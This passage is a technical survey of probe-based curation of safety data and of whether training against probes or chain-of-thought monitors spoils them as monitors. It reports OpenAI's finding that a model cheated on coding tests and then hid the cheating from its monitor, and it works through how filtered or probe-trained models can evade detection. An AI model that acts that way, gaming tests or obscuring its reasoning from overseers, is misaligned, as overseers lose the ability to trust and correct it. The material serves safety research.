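Dropping disputed examples is the simplest option, and it makes sense when there are few of them or when no label could settle the dispute. But unusual examples are the most likely to cause disagreement, so dropping disputed ones can remove unusual refusals that the model would benefit from learning.

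A human reviewer can settle a disagreement if the answer is visible in the text. The reviewer's time is limited, so errors need to appear near the top of the list. For one model in Gulati and Wunder's study, the probe and the judge had no clear difference in area under the curve, but the probe caught 9.3 points more of the errors in the top 5%. Human review is less useful for data that looks harmless but weakens refusals. A person who reads five tips for staying positive will probably agree with the judge that nothing is wrong. Only a training run on such examples can show whether the probe was right.

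Keeping disputed examples and giving them more weight is sensible only after someone has checked the labels, because doubling the weight of a mislabelled preference pair doubles the training signal in the wrong direction. *SP^2DPO* (2026) instead suggests weakening the training signal for uncertain pairs. It multiplies a pair's score by 1/(1 + λu), where u measures how much a language-model annotator's score changes with the wording of its instructions. If λ is 5 and u is 0.2, the score is halved. The paper offers this as an optional safeguard and does not test it exhaustively.

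*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) cites some work that penalises rewards when reward models disagree, and other work that uses their disagreement to choose which comparisons to annotate.

### Tests on language models

No published study appears to have tested using disagreement between probes to choose safety data. The closest evidence comes from general preference data.

Galatolo and Beloucif studied activation-based label propagation, which uses a probe to label new data rather than to check existing labels. They fitted a linear probe to the activations for 500 labelled preference pairs, then used it to label up to 50,000 more, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The table gives the probe's accuracy first, then the accuracy of the same model acting as a judge. Guessing would score 50%.

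| Model | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7 / 49.6 | 75.3 / 49.8 | 62.1 / 50.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 / 48.7 | 79.0 / 66.7 | 60.2 / 54.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 / 51.2 | 77.7 / 85.0 | 62.6 / 63.4 |

The probe did better on HH-RLHF for every model, but Gemma was the better judge on Nectar, so no fixed rule about which to trust would work here.

On HH-RLHF, DPO with 50,000 probe labels outperformed DPO with only the 500 original labels for four of five models. Ordinary training needed between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels to match this. The noisy labels hurt DPO the most and IPO, a variant designed to overfit less, the least.

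Galatolo and Beloucif used every pair because keeping only those on which the probe was most confident barely improved the labels. They treated the probe and the judge as alternatives, which leaves open whether pairs on which both agree would have been better training data.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of disagreement. The researchers collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models and predicted their quality with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen model, much like a committee of probes. They used the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty. They applied different rules to choose two responses per prompt for a judge to compare, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs. The table shows that model's gain in average score on four tests, and a separately trained reward model's gain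 on its own test.

| Rule for choosing two responses | Gain after DPO | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst under randomly sampled estimates (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |

For DPO, choosing by uncertainty alone was worse than choosing at random. The reward model did slightly better with it, but the difference was just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues consider significant. The two successful rules also use the ensemble's uncertainty, but they pair a good response with a much worse one. This fits how DPO learns, since a pair of similar responses offers little contrast.

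Singhal and colleagues got better results by using disagreement to decide first which prompts need an outside label, and then which responses to compare. In AERO, each of 20 reward predictors scores 20 responses to a prompt and votes for the best. When the votes are split, an outside reward model compares the top-scoring response of one randomly chosen predictor with the response whose score relative to that one varies most across the predictors. When the predictors mostly agree, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. For Llama 3.2 1B, AERO used 81,800 outside labels over three runs, compared with 192,000 for ordinary online DPO. At every label budget, it also did better than sending the same share of prompts to the outside model at random.

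Disagreement seems useful for choosing which prompts to get labels for, which is the purpose of query by committee. The evidence for using it to choose responses is weaker. Melikidze and colleagues found that uncertainty alone did worse than chance for DPO, and AERO's comparison with random choice varied only which prompts got outside labels. Those labels came from a reward model rather than people, so it is unclear how well AERO would work with inconsistent human labels.

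A test on safety data would need to separate the effect of disagreement between scores from the effect of their average, because disputed examples may also be longer or more harmful on average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a suitable control for judges, which compares high-disagreement prompts with a group chosen without regard to disagreement but with the same distribution of average scores. A test of probes could use the same design and measure harmful answers and over-refusal after training.

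### Why probes can agree and all be wrong

AERO also shows that agreement within an ensemble does not guarantee reliable labels. Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 pairs that the ensemble had labelled itself, which were the pairs it was most confident about. The outside model agreed with only 76.4% of the labels.

Probes trained on the same data disagree somewhat. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward predictors on one frozen model disagreed because the data was limited and training was partly random. But a flaw in the data affects every probe. Three probes trained on long harmful answers and short refusals may all detect length and give a long, harmless answer a harmfulness score of 0.9, with almost no spread between them. The generated spam in Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments could mislead a whole set of probes in the same way.

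Probes that read the same activations also miss the same information when those activations leave it out. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) shows this with an ensemble of world models, which predict how a scene will change. All the models in the ensemble read the output of one frozen encoder. When the researchers made a change that did not affect this output, the models' predictions stayed exactly the same, so their disagreement did not reveal the change.

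Different models and different training data help less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained probes on 15 models to tell true claims from false ones. If two probes wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

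Suppose two probes each wrongly accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of the false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept 4.6%, so the second probe misses almost half of the first one's errors. In the experiments, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, even though the two probes read different models. Training the probes on separate halves of the data did not reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors but had no consistent effect on that share.

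These were mostly factual claims, and safety probes might behave differently. But probes on a single model have even more in common, which is also a reason to be cautious about using held-out probes as a check after training. Gradient scores might add more variety, since in tests by Kowal and colleagues, projections correlated less with influence functions than with other direction-based scores.

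Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors without using labels, by giving each probe a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two probes both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the four datasets, this check found only 5% to 39% of the false claims that both probes accepted. The probes had often accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the check can't detect because those answers are consistent.

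Gorbett and colleagues tested ways to find false claims among those that two weaker probes had accepted. Stronger probes trained only to recognise truth separated the false claims from the true ones with an area under the curve of 0.90, compared with about 0.82 for a detector trained specifically to find shared errors. A developer may therefore gain more from improving her best probe than from adding similar ones to the committee.

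## The argument that training on a signal spoils it as a monitor

A developer who used a probe to choose training data will probably want to use it again to check the finished model, since it may be the best detector she has. Many safety researchers think she should no longer trust it, and their argument applies to any measurement of a model's internals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a short version of this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." By this he meant that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

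The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the practice of training on a monitoring signal its popular name in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). His rule is to train only on a model's output, never on the method the model used to produce it or on what researchers find when they investigate that method. A developer who breaks the rule loses the ability to see what the model is doing in the cases where she most needs it.

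Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The signal is an imperfect proxy, so some bad behaviour gets a clean reading.
2. Training that favours clean readings favours better behaviour, and also bad behaviour that the signal misses.
3. Training produces bad behaviour that the signal misses often enough to matter.
4. The developer needs the same signal later, or another signal that fails in the same cases.

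If all four premises are true, a clean reading after training is weak evidence that the model is safe. Hardly anyone disputes that today's signals are imperfect, and the second premise mostly follows from this. If an honest answer and a well-disguised dishonest one both get a clean reading, training that uses only the reading rewards them equally. How often training produces the disguised kind is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how strong the training pressure is and whether the bad behaviour has other advantages. The developer can partly control whether the last premise holds by keeping another detector in reserve.

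### Evidence from written reasoning

Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI study of chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by returning what the tests expected without doing the work. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a monitor that read this reasoning was far more accurate than one that read only the model's actions.

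The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. At first this worked, producing a more capable model that cheated no more than one trained without the monitor. With further training, however, the model kept cheating but wrote harmless-looking reasoning, and the monitor no longer caught it. The model cheated less often than before, but the researchers could not have known it was still cheating without an independent way to measure cheating, which real tasks often lack.

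This supports the second and third premises, but in a setting that favours them. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, and cheating was a good way to get a high score. Filtering Alpaca with a frozen probe is much milder, because nothing in the data rewards the model for being harmful, and the people and programs that wrote it never adjusted their writing to the probe.

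The OpenAI researchers also raised a concern about developers who use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks. The loopholes that remain are the ones the monitor can't detect, so training on the repaired tasks could teach exactly the kind of cheating that the monitor misses. The researchers had no evidence that this happens, but thought it needed study. Dropping the examples that a probe flags could have the same effect, because any bad examples left in the data are ones the probe missed.

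The industry has partly adopted the rule for written reasoning. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommended that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal. Even Mowshowitz's rule of training only on outputs doesn't fully protect the chain of thought as a monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can also make its reasoning look safe.

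### What a filter leaves behind

A filter can lose its value as a check without any such adaptation. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are bad. A filter flags 2,000 examples, including 900 of the bad ones, and the developer drops all 2,000. The remaining 8,000 include the 100 bad examples that the filter missed.

She now runs the same filter over the remaining data at the same threshold. It flags nothing, because she has already removed everything it would flag. Its detection rate on bad examples therefore falls from 90% to zero.

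Before the filtering, a count of zero flags would have been strong evidence that the data was clean, since 1,000 bad examples would have produced about 900 flags. After the filtering, the count is zero however many bad examples remain. The filter was still useful because it cut the share of bad examples from 10% to 1.25%, but she can't learn the remaining share from the count.

One might hope that dropping a fifth of the data changes too little to cause such a problem. The usual way to measure the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier each example has become. If the developer keeps a share f of N examples, an example she keeps goes from a probability of 1/N to 1/(fN), so

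$$D=\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}\frac{1}{fN}\,\log\frac{1/(fN)}{1/N}=\log\frac{1}{f}$$

With f = 0.8, this shift is log 1.25, or 0.22 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). That is small, about a third of the information in one fair coin flip.

It does limit one kind of damage. No type of example can become more than 1.25 times as common as it was, so the bad examples that the filter misses rise only from 1% of the data to 1.25%. But the divergence is an average over the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which bad examples remain. If the filter had flagged the 900 bad examples and no good ones, the shift would be just 0.09 nats, but the filter would still miss just as many bad examples.

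A small shift in the data can also change the trained model a lot. DataShield, for example, roughly halved Llama 3.1 8B's harmful answers by removing a fifth of the Alpaca examples. The 0.22 nats therefore doesn't limit how far the model's behaviour moves.

Keeping only a small subset, such as the 5% of conversations that Kowal and colleagues selected for their low projections, is riskier in this respect than dropping the worst examples. Selecting 5% shifts the distribution by 3.0 nats. If a harmful kind of example happened to have very low projections, it could become up to 20 times as common in the training data.

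The same probe may do better on the trained model than it did on the training data. Suppose the filter missed the 100 examples because of accidents of wording. Those accidents won't all recur when the trained model shows the same fault on new prompts, so the probe could again catch most cases. But if the 100 examples share a pattern the probe doesn't detect, such as harmful advice phrased as a list of tips, the model is likely to learn that pattern, and the probe will probably miss it again. The model may also learn something broader than the examples show. A probe that missed bad career advice could still detect the general malice that training on the advice produced.

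A second probe that also misses 10% of bad examples would find 90 of the 100 that the first probe missed if the two probes' errors were independent, but only 54 if their errors had a correlation of 0.4, as in the earlier example on shared errors.

Real filters are more likely to fail when someone writes the data to get past them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

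### How much pressure each use puts on the signal

Uses of internal signals range from reading a score to training the model's weights to lower it. Some give a model more opportunity than others to end up behaving badly without the signal showing it. The table lists them from the least pressure to the most.

| Use of the score | What the score affects | How bad behaviour can end up with a clean reading |
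|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data | Nothing, until somebody acts on it | Only through the signal's ordinary errors |
| Filtering once with a frozen model | Which existing examples the model trains on | The model learns from bad examples that the filter missed |
| Filtering and retraining until the score looks good | Which trained model the developer keeps | She keeps a model that is bad in a way the score misses |
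| Using the score as a label or reward | Which responses training makes more likely | Training strengthens bad responses that score well |
| Training directly through the probe | The weights themselves | Training moves the activations until the probe reads clean |

A researcher who only inspects scores puts no pressure on them. But researchers rarely stop there, because people inspect data in order to improve it. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects the monitored model or any other model as pressure on the monitor. He quotes a fable in which the chain of thought is shielded from gradients but is still under selection pressure.

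Most of the curation methods in the earlier sections filter the data only once. The model that computes the scores stays frozen, so fine-tuning can't change them. The examples already exist, so nothing in the process writes new ones that evade the filter. The blind spot in the example above remains, but there is little to enlarge it.

**Filtering and retraining until the score looks good.** Now the developer also scores the trained model, and starts again with different data or settings if the score is bad. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 20 of every 100 training runs produce a safe model, and all 20 get a good score. The other 80 produce an unsafe model, and 8 of those also get a good score.

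If she trains once and gives up if the probe flags the model, she releases an unsafe model 8% of the time. If she retrains until the reading is clean, she always releases a model, and it is unsafe in 8 of 28 cases, or 29%. This is still much better than releasing the first model unchecked, which would be unsafe 80% of the time. But the probe can't recognise any of the unsafe models she releases, and she learns nothing by running it again, because she would have kept retraining until the reading was clean.

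In this example the runs are independent, and the probe misses the same share of unsafe models every time. If the developer notices which changes to the data improve the reading and makes more of them, the share of undetected failures could grow, because some of those changes may affect only the reading. At 40 undetected failures per 100 runs, two-thirds of the clean models would be unsafe. Training for new abilities between rounds adds to the risk, because it can create new bad habits each time and the filter removes only the ones it detects.

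**Labels and rewards.** Scores that a frozen model assigns to existing preference pairs, as in the reward shaping from Goodfire's study of preference data, are close to filtering. The situation changes when the model being trained also writes the responses. In reinforcement learning the aim is to raise the expected reward r over the model's own responses y to a prompt x, and the standard formula for the gradient is

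$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\right]$$

The formula makes each response more likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose a developer curates her data by sampling responses from her model, dropping the ones a probe flags, and fine-tuning the model on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the log-probability of each response that passed and leaves out the others. The formula gives the same sum when r is 1 for responses that pass and 0 for the others, so the weights move in the same direction. The two updates differ only by a constant factor, because fine-tuning averages over the responses that passed and the formula averages over all of them.

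The match is exact for the first training step. After that, the weights differ from those that generated the responses, and the match gets worse until the developer samples again. A developer who repeats the cycle is therefore doing reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward from the probe. The match doesn't hold for text written by people or other models, because training on it doesn't strengthen anything the model produced itself.

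Suppose that of 100 sampled responses, 40 are good, 50 are bad in a way the probe detects, and 10 are bad in a way it misses. The filter keeps the 40 good responses and the 10 bad ones that the probe missed. If the model learns to write responses in those proportions, 20% of its responses are bad, down from 60%. But the probe now misses all of the bad responses, when before it missed only a sixth of them.

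More rounds of the same filter change nothing, because everything the model writes now passes. Hidden cheats need some other advantage to keep becoming more common. Suppose the developer also keeps only the responses that pass a coding test, which hidden cheats always pass and honest attempts pass half the time. Each round then doubles the ratio of cheats to honest answers. If cheats start at 20% of responses, they reach 80% after four rounds, and the probe flags none of them. This is roughly the situation in OpenAI's coding tasks. Ordinary chat data usually has no comparable reward for misbehaving.

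When a developer uses a probe as the reward, the gradient does not pass through the probe. Training can make a response less likely, but it does not directly push the model to write the same response with different activations. If the developer instead adds the probe's reading to the loss and differentiates it, the gradient directly pushes every weight toward doing so.

The compliance probe from the first section, with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), reads 0.6 for the activation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The smallest change that brings the reading to zero moves the activation in the direction opposite to the weights, to about (1.46, −1.20, 0.77). This may or may not change what the model does. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so the model can carry the same information along many other directions while the reading stays at zero.

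The table is ordered by pressure on the signal itself, and damage to other detectors could follow a different order. Some researchers guess that training through one probe mostly breaks that probe, because the easiest solution is to move the activations away from a single direction. A reward, by contrast, has to work through the model's behaviour, and behaviour that gets a clean reading from one probe may get a clean reading from many.

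### Which premise each reply disputes

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, calls the argument entirely right for language models. He allows an exception if researchers ever understand models well enough that no bad thought could go undetected. That would remove the first premise, but he considers it unlikely.

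Byrnes's own exception concerns the second premise. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes takes this as evidence that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity in its learned model of the world, much as a probe does. Yet people don't generally stop believing in the suffering to feel better. He explains that beliefs change when predictions fail, while rewards change what a person wants. The detector reads the beliefs, but the reward it triggers doesn't directly alter them.

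Byrnes added a correction shortly after publishing. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans available, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. If the system happens to carry out the second plan and gets rewarded, it will do so more often, even though no learning process created that plan to evade the alarm. He still considers the design much less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe.

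Curating with a frozen model has a similar advantage because the scores come from a copy that fine-tuning doesn't change, so training can't distort the activations behind them. Byrnes's correction still applies, since selection can favour whatever the copy doesn't detect. The advantage disappears when the developer runs the probe on the trained model, whose activations fine-tuning has changed.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, mainly disputes the third premise. In a February 2026 passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026), he argued that it is reasonable to study training on internals. He thinks all safety training puts pressure on some proxy for good behaviour. Developers already train on the model's outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept that but forbid training on internals. Some goals may also be easier to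 specify using internals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason rather than only because it knows somebody is watching.

The comparison with outputs is a good one. Developers have trained chatbots with reward models for years, and a reward model is usually a language model with a linear readout on its last layer, so it is a kind of probe on a model other than the one being trained. But someone who treats outputs and internals alike could also object to training on both. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes John Wentworth's objection to training even against detectors of bad outputs, on the grounds that this fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to find.

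Nanda argues more specifically that training usually takes the easiest route to a lower loss. A probe therefore has to withstand a great deal if a model can do well on a task only by defeating it, but if the model can do well by behaving honestly, the probe only has to make evasion less attractive than honesty. If so, the third premise holds only for some training. The arithmetic with the coding test is consistent with this, since the hidden cheats took over because the test rewarded them and stayed at 20% without it.

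He is more worried about retraining the probe at intervals while the model trains. Training against a frozen probe can move the information to where that probe no longer detects it, but a new probe may still find it. If the developer keeps refitting the probe, each such move stops working, and the model may end up with representations that no simple probe can read. He expects this outcome but does not present it as a finding. He also suspects that using internals to train for something like tidier code would harm safety monitoring less than using them to train out deception.

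Other defenders of training on internals distinguish rewards from direct gradients. They argue that a reward gives no direct information about how to change the activations, so the model has to evade the probe mostly by changing what it writes, which a person may notice. This is a fair reason to prefer rewards over passing gradients through the probe. It gives less reason to think rewards are safe, because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor was also used only as a reward, and the model learned to evade it.

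Goodfire, whose plans prompted much of this debate, hopes to weaken the first premise. It wants to break a model into parts with known meanings, predict what a given training example would change, and adjust what the model learns from it. If the parts were complete and correctly labelled, few harmful changes could go undetected. Critics reply that nobody can yet label all the parts, so whatever the developer blocks can return through the ones she doesn't understand. SAE features and persona vectors have this limitation today.

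Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the most useful answer to the fourth premise. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, he accepts the danger and says that people have suspected since at least 2023 that training away bad thoughts would produce disguised ones. He values keeping a model's reasoning free of training pressure mainly because this lets researchers study how training shapes the model's thinking. But he would still let a developer train on some measures of good behaviour, provided that she keeps another for checking and trains on nothing remotely similar to it.

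*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reaches the related conclusion that proxies are far more useful for evaluation if they are kept out of training, so developers should decide which to train on and which to reserve for evaluation. It suggests that training on several strong, diverse proxies may be safe, but calls the danger of disguised misbehaviour serious.

The dispute therefore depends on which detectors fail together, which is hard to settle in advance. A developer might filter data with a probe at layer 14 and hold back a probe at layer 20, trained on other examples, for monitoring. The evidence on shared errors suggests that the second probe could miss many of the same cases. A detector that works differently, such as a human reviewer or a test of the model's behaviour, is a better one to hold back, though reviewers can't recognise damaging data that looks harmless and behavioural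 tests cover only the prompts someone thought of. Internals have an advantage over written reasoning because a developer can always fit a new probe to the trained model, whereas a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning can't find plans the model has stopped writing down.

Nanda also questions the premise, since he doesn't think anyone has shown that internal signals are good enough to serve as a final test. He knows of no lie detector that he would trust. If the monitor was never reliable, developers lose less by training on it. But that is a weak reason to spoil a signal that might improve, and it would be more persuasive if the developer had a better check to fall back on. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic makes the related point that leaving written reasoning out of training is probably wise, but a sufficiently capable deceptive model could still leave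 its deception out of that reasoning.

Holding a signal back is also harder than it seems. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that developers can easily apply training pressure to properties they meant to reserve for evaluation. One of its examples is training on scenarios that resemble the tests, which might teach a model to recognise when it is being tested. With curated data, this could happen if one team filters the data with a compliance direction and another team, unaware of this, uses a probe for the same property to approve the release.

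## Whether monitors still worked after training

Since 2025 several groups have trained models on probe scores and then checked whether probes could still detect the targeted behaviour. Most report that they could, but they don't all mean the same thing by this, and a developer can rely on some of the results much more than on others.

### Three ways to test a monitor

In the strictest test, the developer runs the original probe on the fine-tuned model without changing the probe's weights or threshold. A held-out test uses a different probe for the same property, which she built in advance and kept out of both training and data selection. In a refit test, she trains a new probe on activations from the fine-tuned model.

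Even the result of the same-probe test can depend on the metric. Suppose three harmful answers score 3, 4 and 5, three harmless ones score −3, −2 and −1, and the probe flags anything above zero. If training then lowers every score by 6, the harmful answers score −3, −2 and −1 and the harmless ones −9, −8 and −7. The area under the curve (AUC) is still 1, because every harmful answer still ranks above every harmless one, but the probe no longer flags anything. Most papers report AUC, and by that measure the probe still works.

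A held-out probe can show that a model has adapted to the quirks of another probe, but it won't catch errors that both probes share.

Refitting the probe usually gives the best scores but the weakest assurance. The developer needs labelled examples of the new model's bad behaviour, so she must already have another way to recognise it. If the model has learned to disguise some of its bad answers and her grader misses them, she will label them as good, and the new probe will learn to pass them. A good refit score shows that someone with the right labels could build a working monitor, but not that the existing one still works.

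Examples of misbehaviour may also be scarce. If the new model misbehaves in one answer out of 1,000, finding ten cases requires grading about 10,000 answers. Ten can be enough for an easy concept, as Tyagi and Heimersheim found with spam. For dishonesty, they used questions that the model had answered correctly when asked plainly, so a contrary answer later counted as a lie, but few other kinds of misbehaviour are so easy to check.

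### Preference pairs chosen by a probe

Nobody seems to have published the most relevant experiment for data curation, which would be to filter a dataset with a probe, train on the rest, and run the same probe on the new model. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) came closest, by using a probe to choose preference pairs.

The experiment used Gemma 3 1B before any alignment training, because the finished chat model was hardly ever toxic. The model responded to toxic comments from an online discussion forum, and a text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. A linear probe was then trained on 500 labelled responses, using the average activation at layer 20.

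The model then wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. Wehner and Fritz used the response with the lowest probe score as the accepted one and the response with the highest as the rejected one, and trained the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO. The probe read only the original model, and its score never entered the loss. In this respect the method resembles filtering, although the model wrote the responses itself. For comparison, they also chose pairs using the average of ten probes and, separately, the text classifier.

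In a separate experiment, the model learned to reproduce 10,000 toxic comments. The loss included the probe's estimate of toxicity, so gradients passed through the probe during training.

The table shows the share of toxic responses to 100 new comments and the AUC of each kind of probe after training. Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic.

| Training | Toxic responses | Same probe | Held-out probes | Refit probes |
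|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses pairs | 11% | not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses pairs | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose pairs | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

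Choosing pairs with a probe reduced toxicity by more than a third, and the probe still ranked responses almost perfectly. Detection was worse when the text classifier chose the pairs, which is surprising because that training didn't use a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that because DPO trains the model to distinguish accepted from rejected responses, pairs chosen by a probe encourage the model to keep the features that the probe reads. This explanation seems weak, because the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two texts, regardless of how they were chosen.

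Noise could account for much of the difference. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once, and the gap between 11% and 15% is four responses. After training with the text classifier, the refit probes also did worse than the held-out probes, which is odd because a probe fitted to the new model should normally do at least as well. That model was the least toxic, so it produced the fewest toxic examples. If the refit probes also learned from 500 responses, only about 55 of those responses were toxic.

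Training through the probe lowered its AUC by about 0.03 compared with ordinary training, while probes refit after training did as well as before. This was a mild test, because the penalty lowered toxicity by only three percentage points, and making it 1,000 times stronger did not reliably lower toxicity further. Wehner and Fritz believe that training mostly lowered all the scores and kept their order. If so, the original threshold would have missed more toxic responses than these AUCs suggest.

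The held-out probes were only partly independent. Each was trained on a different set of responses, and the average cosine similarity between probes was only 0.25. But they all used the same layer and the same classifier's labels, so they would probably all miss toxicity that the classifier missed.

### Training through fixed and updated probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) applied far more optimization pressure to their probes. They started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a copy of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the refusal direction.

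At each step the model wrote new answers, and a probe gave every token a score z, where a score above zero meant harmful. The token's loss was

$$\max(0,\;1+z)$$

so a score of 0.5 costs 1.5 and any score of −1 or lower costs nothing. A second term in the loss kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones. In one version the probe stayed fixed. In the other, the researchers updated it after every step by running the same 1,500 labelled texts through the current model.

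The loss penalizes high scores but doesn't keep harmful and harmless answers apart, so a model can minimize it against a fixed probe by shifting all of its activations in one direction. With fixed probes, the loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers, because the scores for harmful and harmless answers had dropped below the threshold together. Updated probes rotated by as much as 90 degrees to follow the shift, and the models trained with them became much safer.

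The table shows results for single linear probes. The harm score is an average over 40 harmful requests and runs from 0 to 1.

| Starting model | Probe during training | Harm score | AUC of refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B without refusals | None (before training) | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B without refusals | Fixed | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B without refusals | Updated | 0.22 | 0.90 |
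| Mistral 7B | None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | Fixed | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | Updated | 0.06 | 0.87 |

Across all the models trained with updated probes, including some trained against sixteen probes at once, refit probes had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness. Libon and colleagues take this as evidence that a developer can train on a probe without losing the ability to monitor the model. The result does show that the models still contained information about harmfulness. But the refit scores in the last column barely differ between runs where training worked and runs where it failed, so a good score is almost no evidence of how safe a model is.

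The refit probes' scores also come from labelled texts in a dataset, not from answers that the trained models had written. They show that a model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text when it processes them, an ability it may well need to avoid harmful answers. They don't show whether a probe would catch the harmful answers that the trained model still writes.

The same method made a reasoning model, Qwen3 14B, more honest. On 100 questions from the MASK test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes, 0.70 with sets of non-linear probes, and 0.75 with sets of linear probes. Refit probes had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on examples of instructed lying similar to those used in training. On MASK itself, the AUC was only about 0.7 both before and after training, so training hadn't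 damaged the monitor, but it had never worked well on the kind of lying that the honesty score measures.

The safer models hardly ever refused. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the selected models trained with updated probes. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the retrained Llama said a "bomb" was an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses appeared to comply but left out anything usable, and many, especially from Mistral, broke down into repetition. The probe penalises harmful activations but doesn't specify a good answer, so the model can avoid the penalty without refusing. The honesty training had no such side effect.

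This safety was also fragile. When Libon and colleagues fine-tuned one of the safer Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, its harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The score of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had normal safety training, went from 0.11 to 0.12. A developer who trains this way would have to be particularly careful about ordinary fine-tuning data.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports the same pattern. Fixed probes failed, updated ones reduced harmful answers, and a fresh probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer. The set-up is very similar, so this is probably an earlier version of the same work and adds little independent evidence.

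Both papers bear on Neel Nanda's worry that repeated refitting could push a model towards representations that no simple probe can read. They show little sign of this. When the researchers trained a new probe from scratch after every step, some later layers became harder to read, but the best layer stayed almost as readable as before. However, the harmfulness training was very short, with at most 50 steps of 16 prompts each.

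### Rewards from a frozen copy

Libon and colleagues kept the probe fixed but applied it to the activations of the model being trained. A developer can instead run the new model's text through an unchanged copy of the model and apply the probe to the copy's activations, as in curation with a frozen model.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of Gemma 3 12B to teach the model to correct its own factual errors. One pair of probes located factual claims in the model's answers and estimated which were false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each doubtful claim. A second pair of probes read the frozen copy and rewarded good retractions and corrections.

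The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model writing fewer of them on its own. The rest came from correcting claims and from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which led the model to make fewer false claims later in the answer.

Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model by using them to pick the best of 32 attempts at each correction, with the probes reading either the frozen copy or the trained model. The success rates were almost identical. The comparison used the same probes on both models, but it covers only one training run, and picking the best attempt depends only on the order of the scores, not the exact scores.

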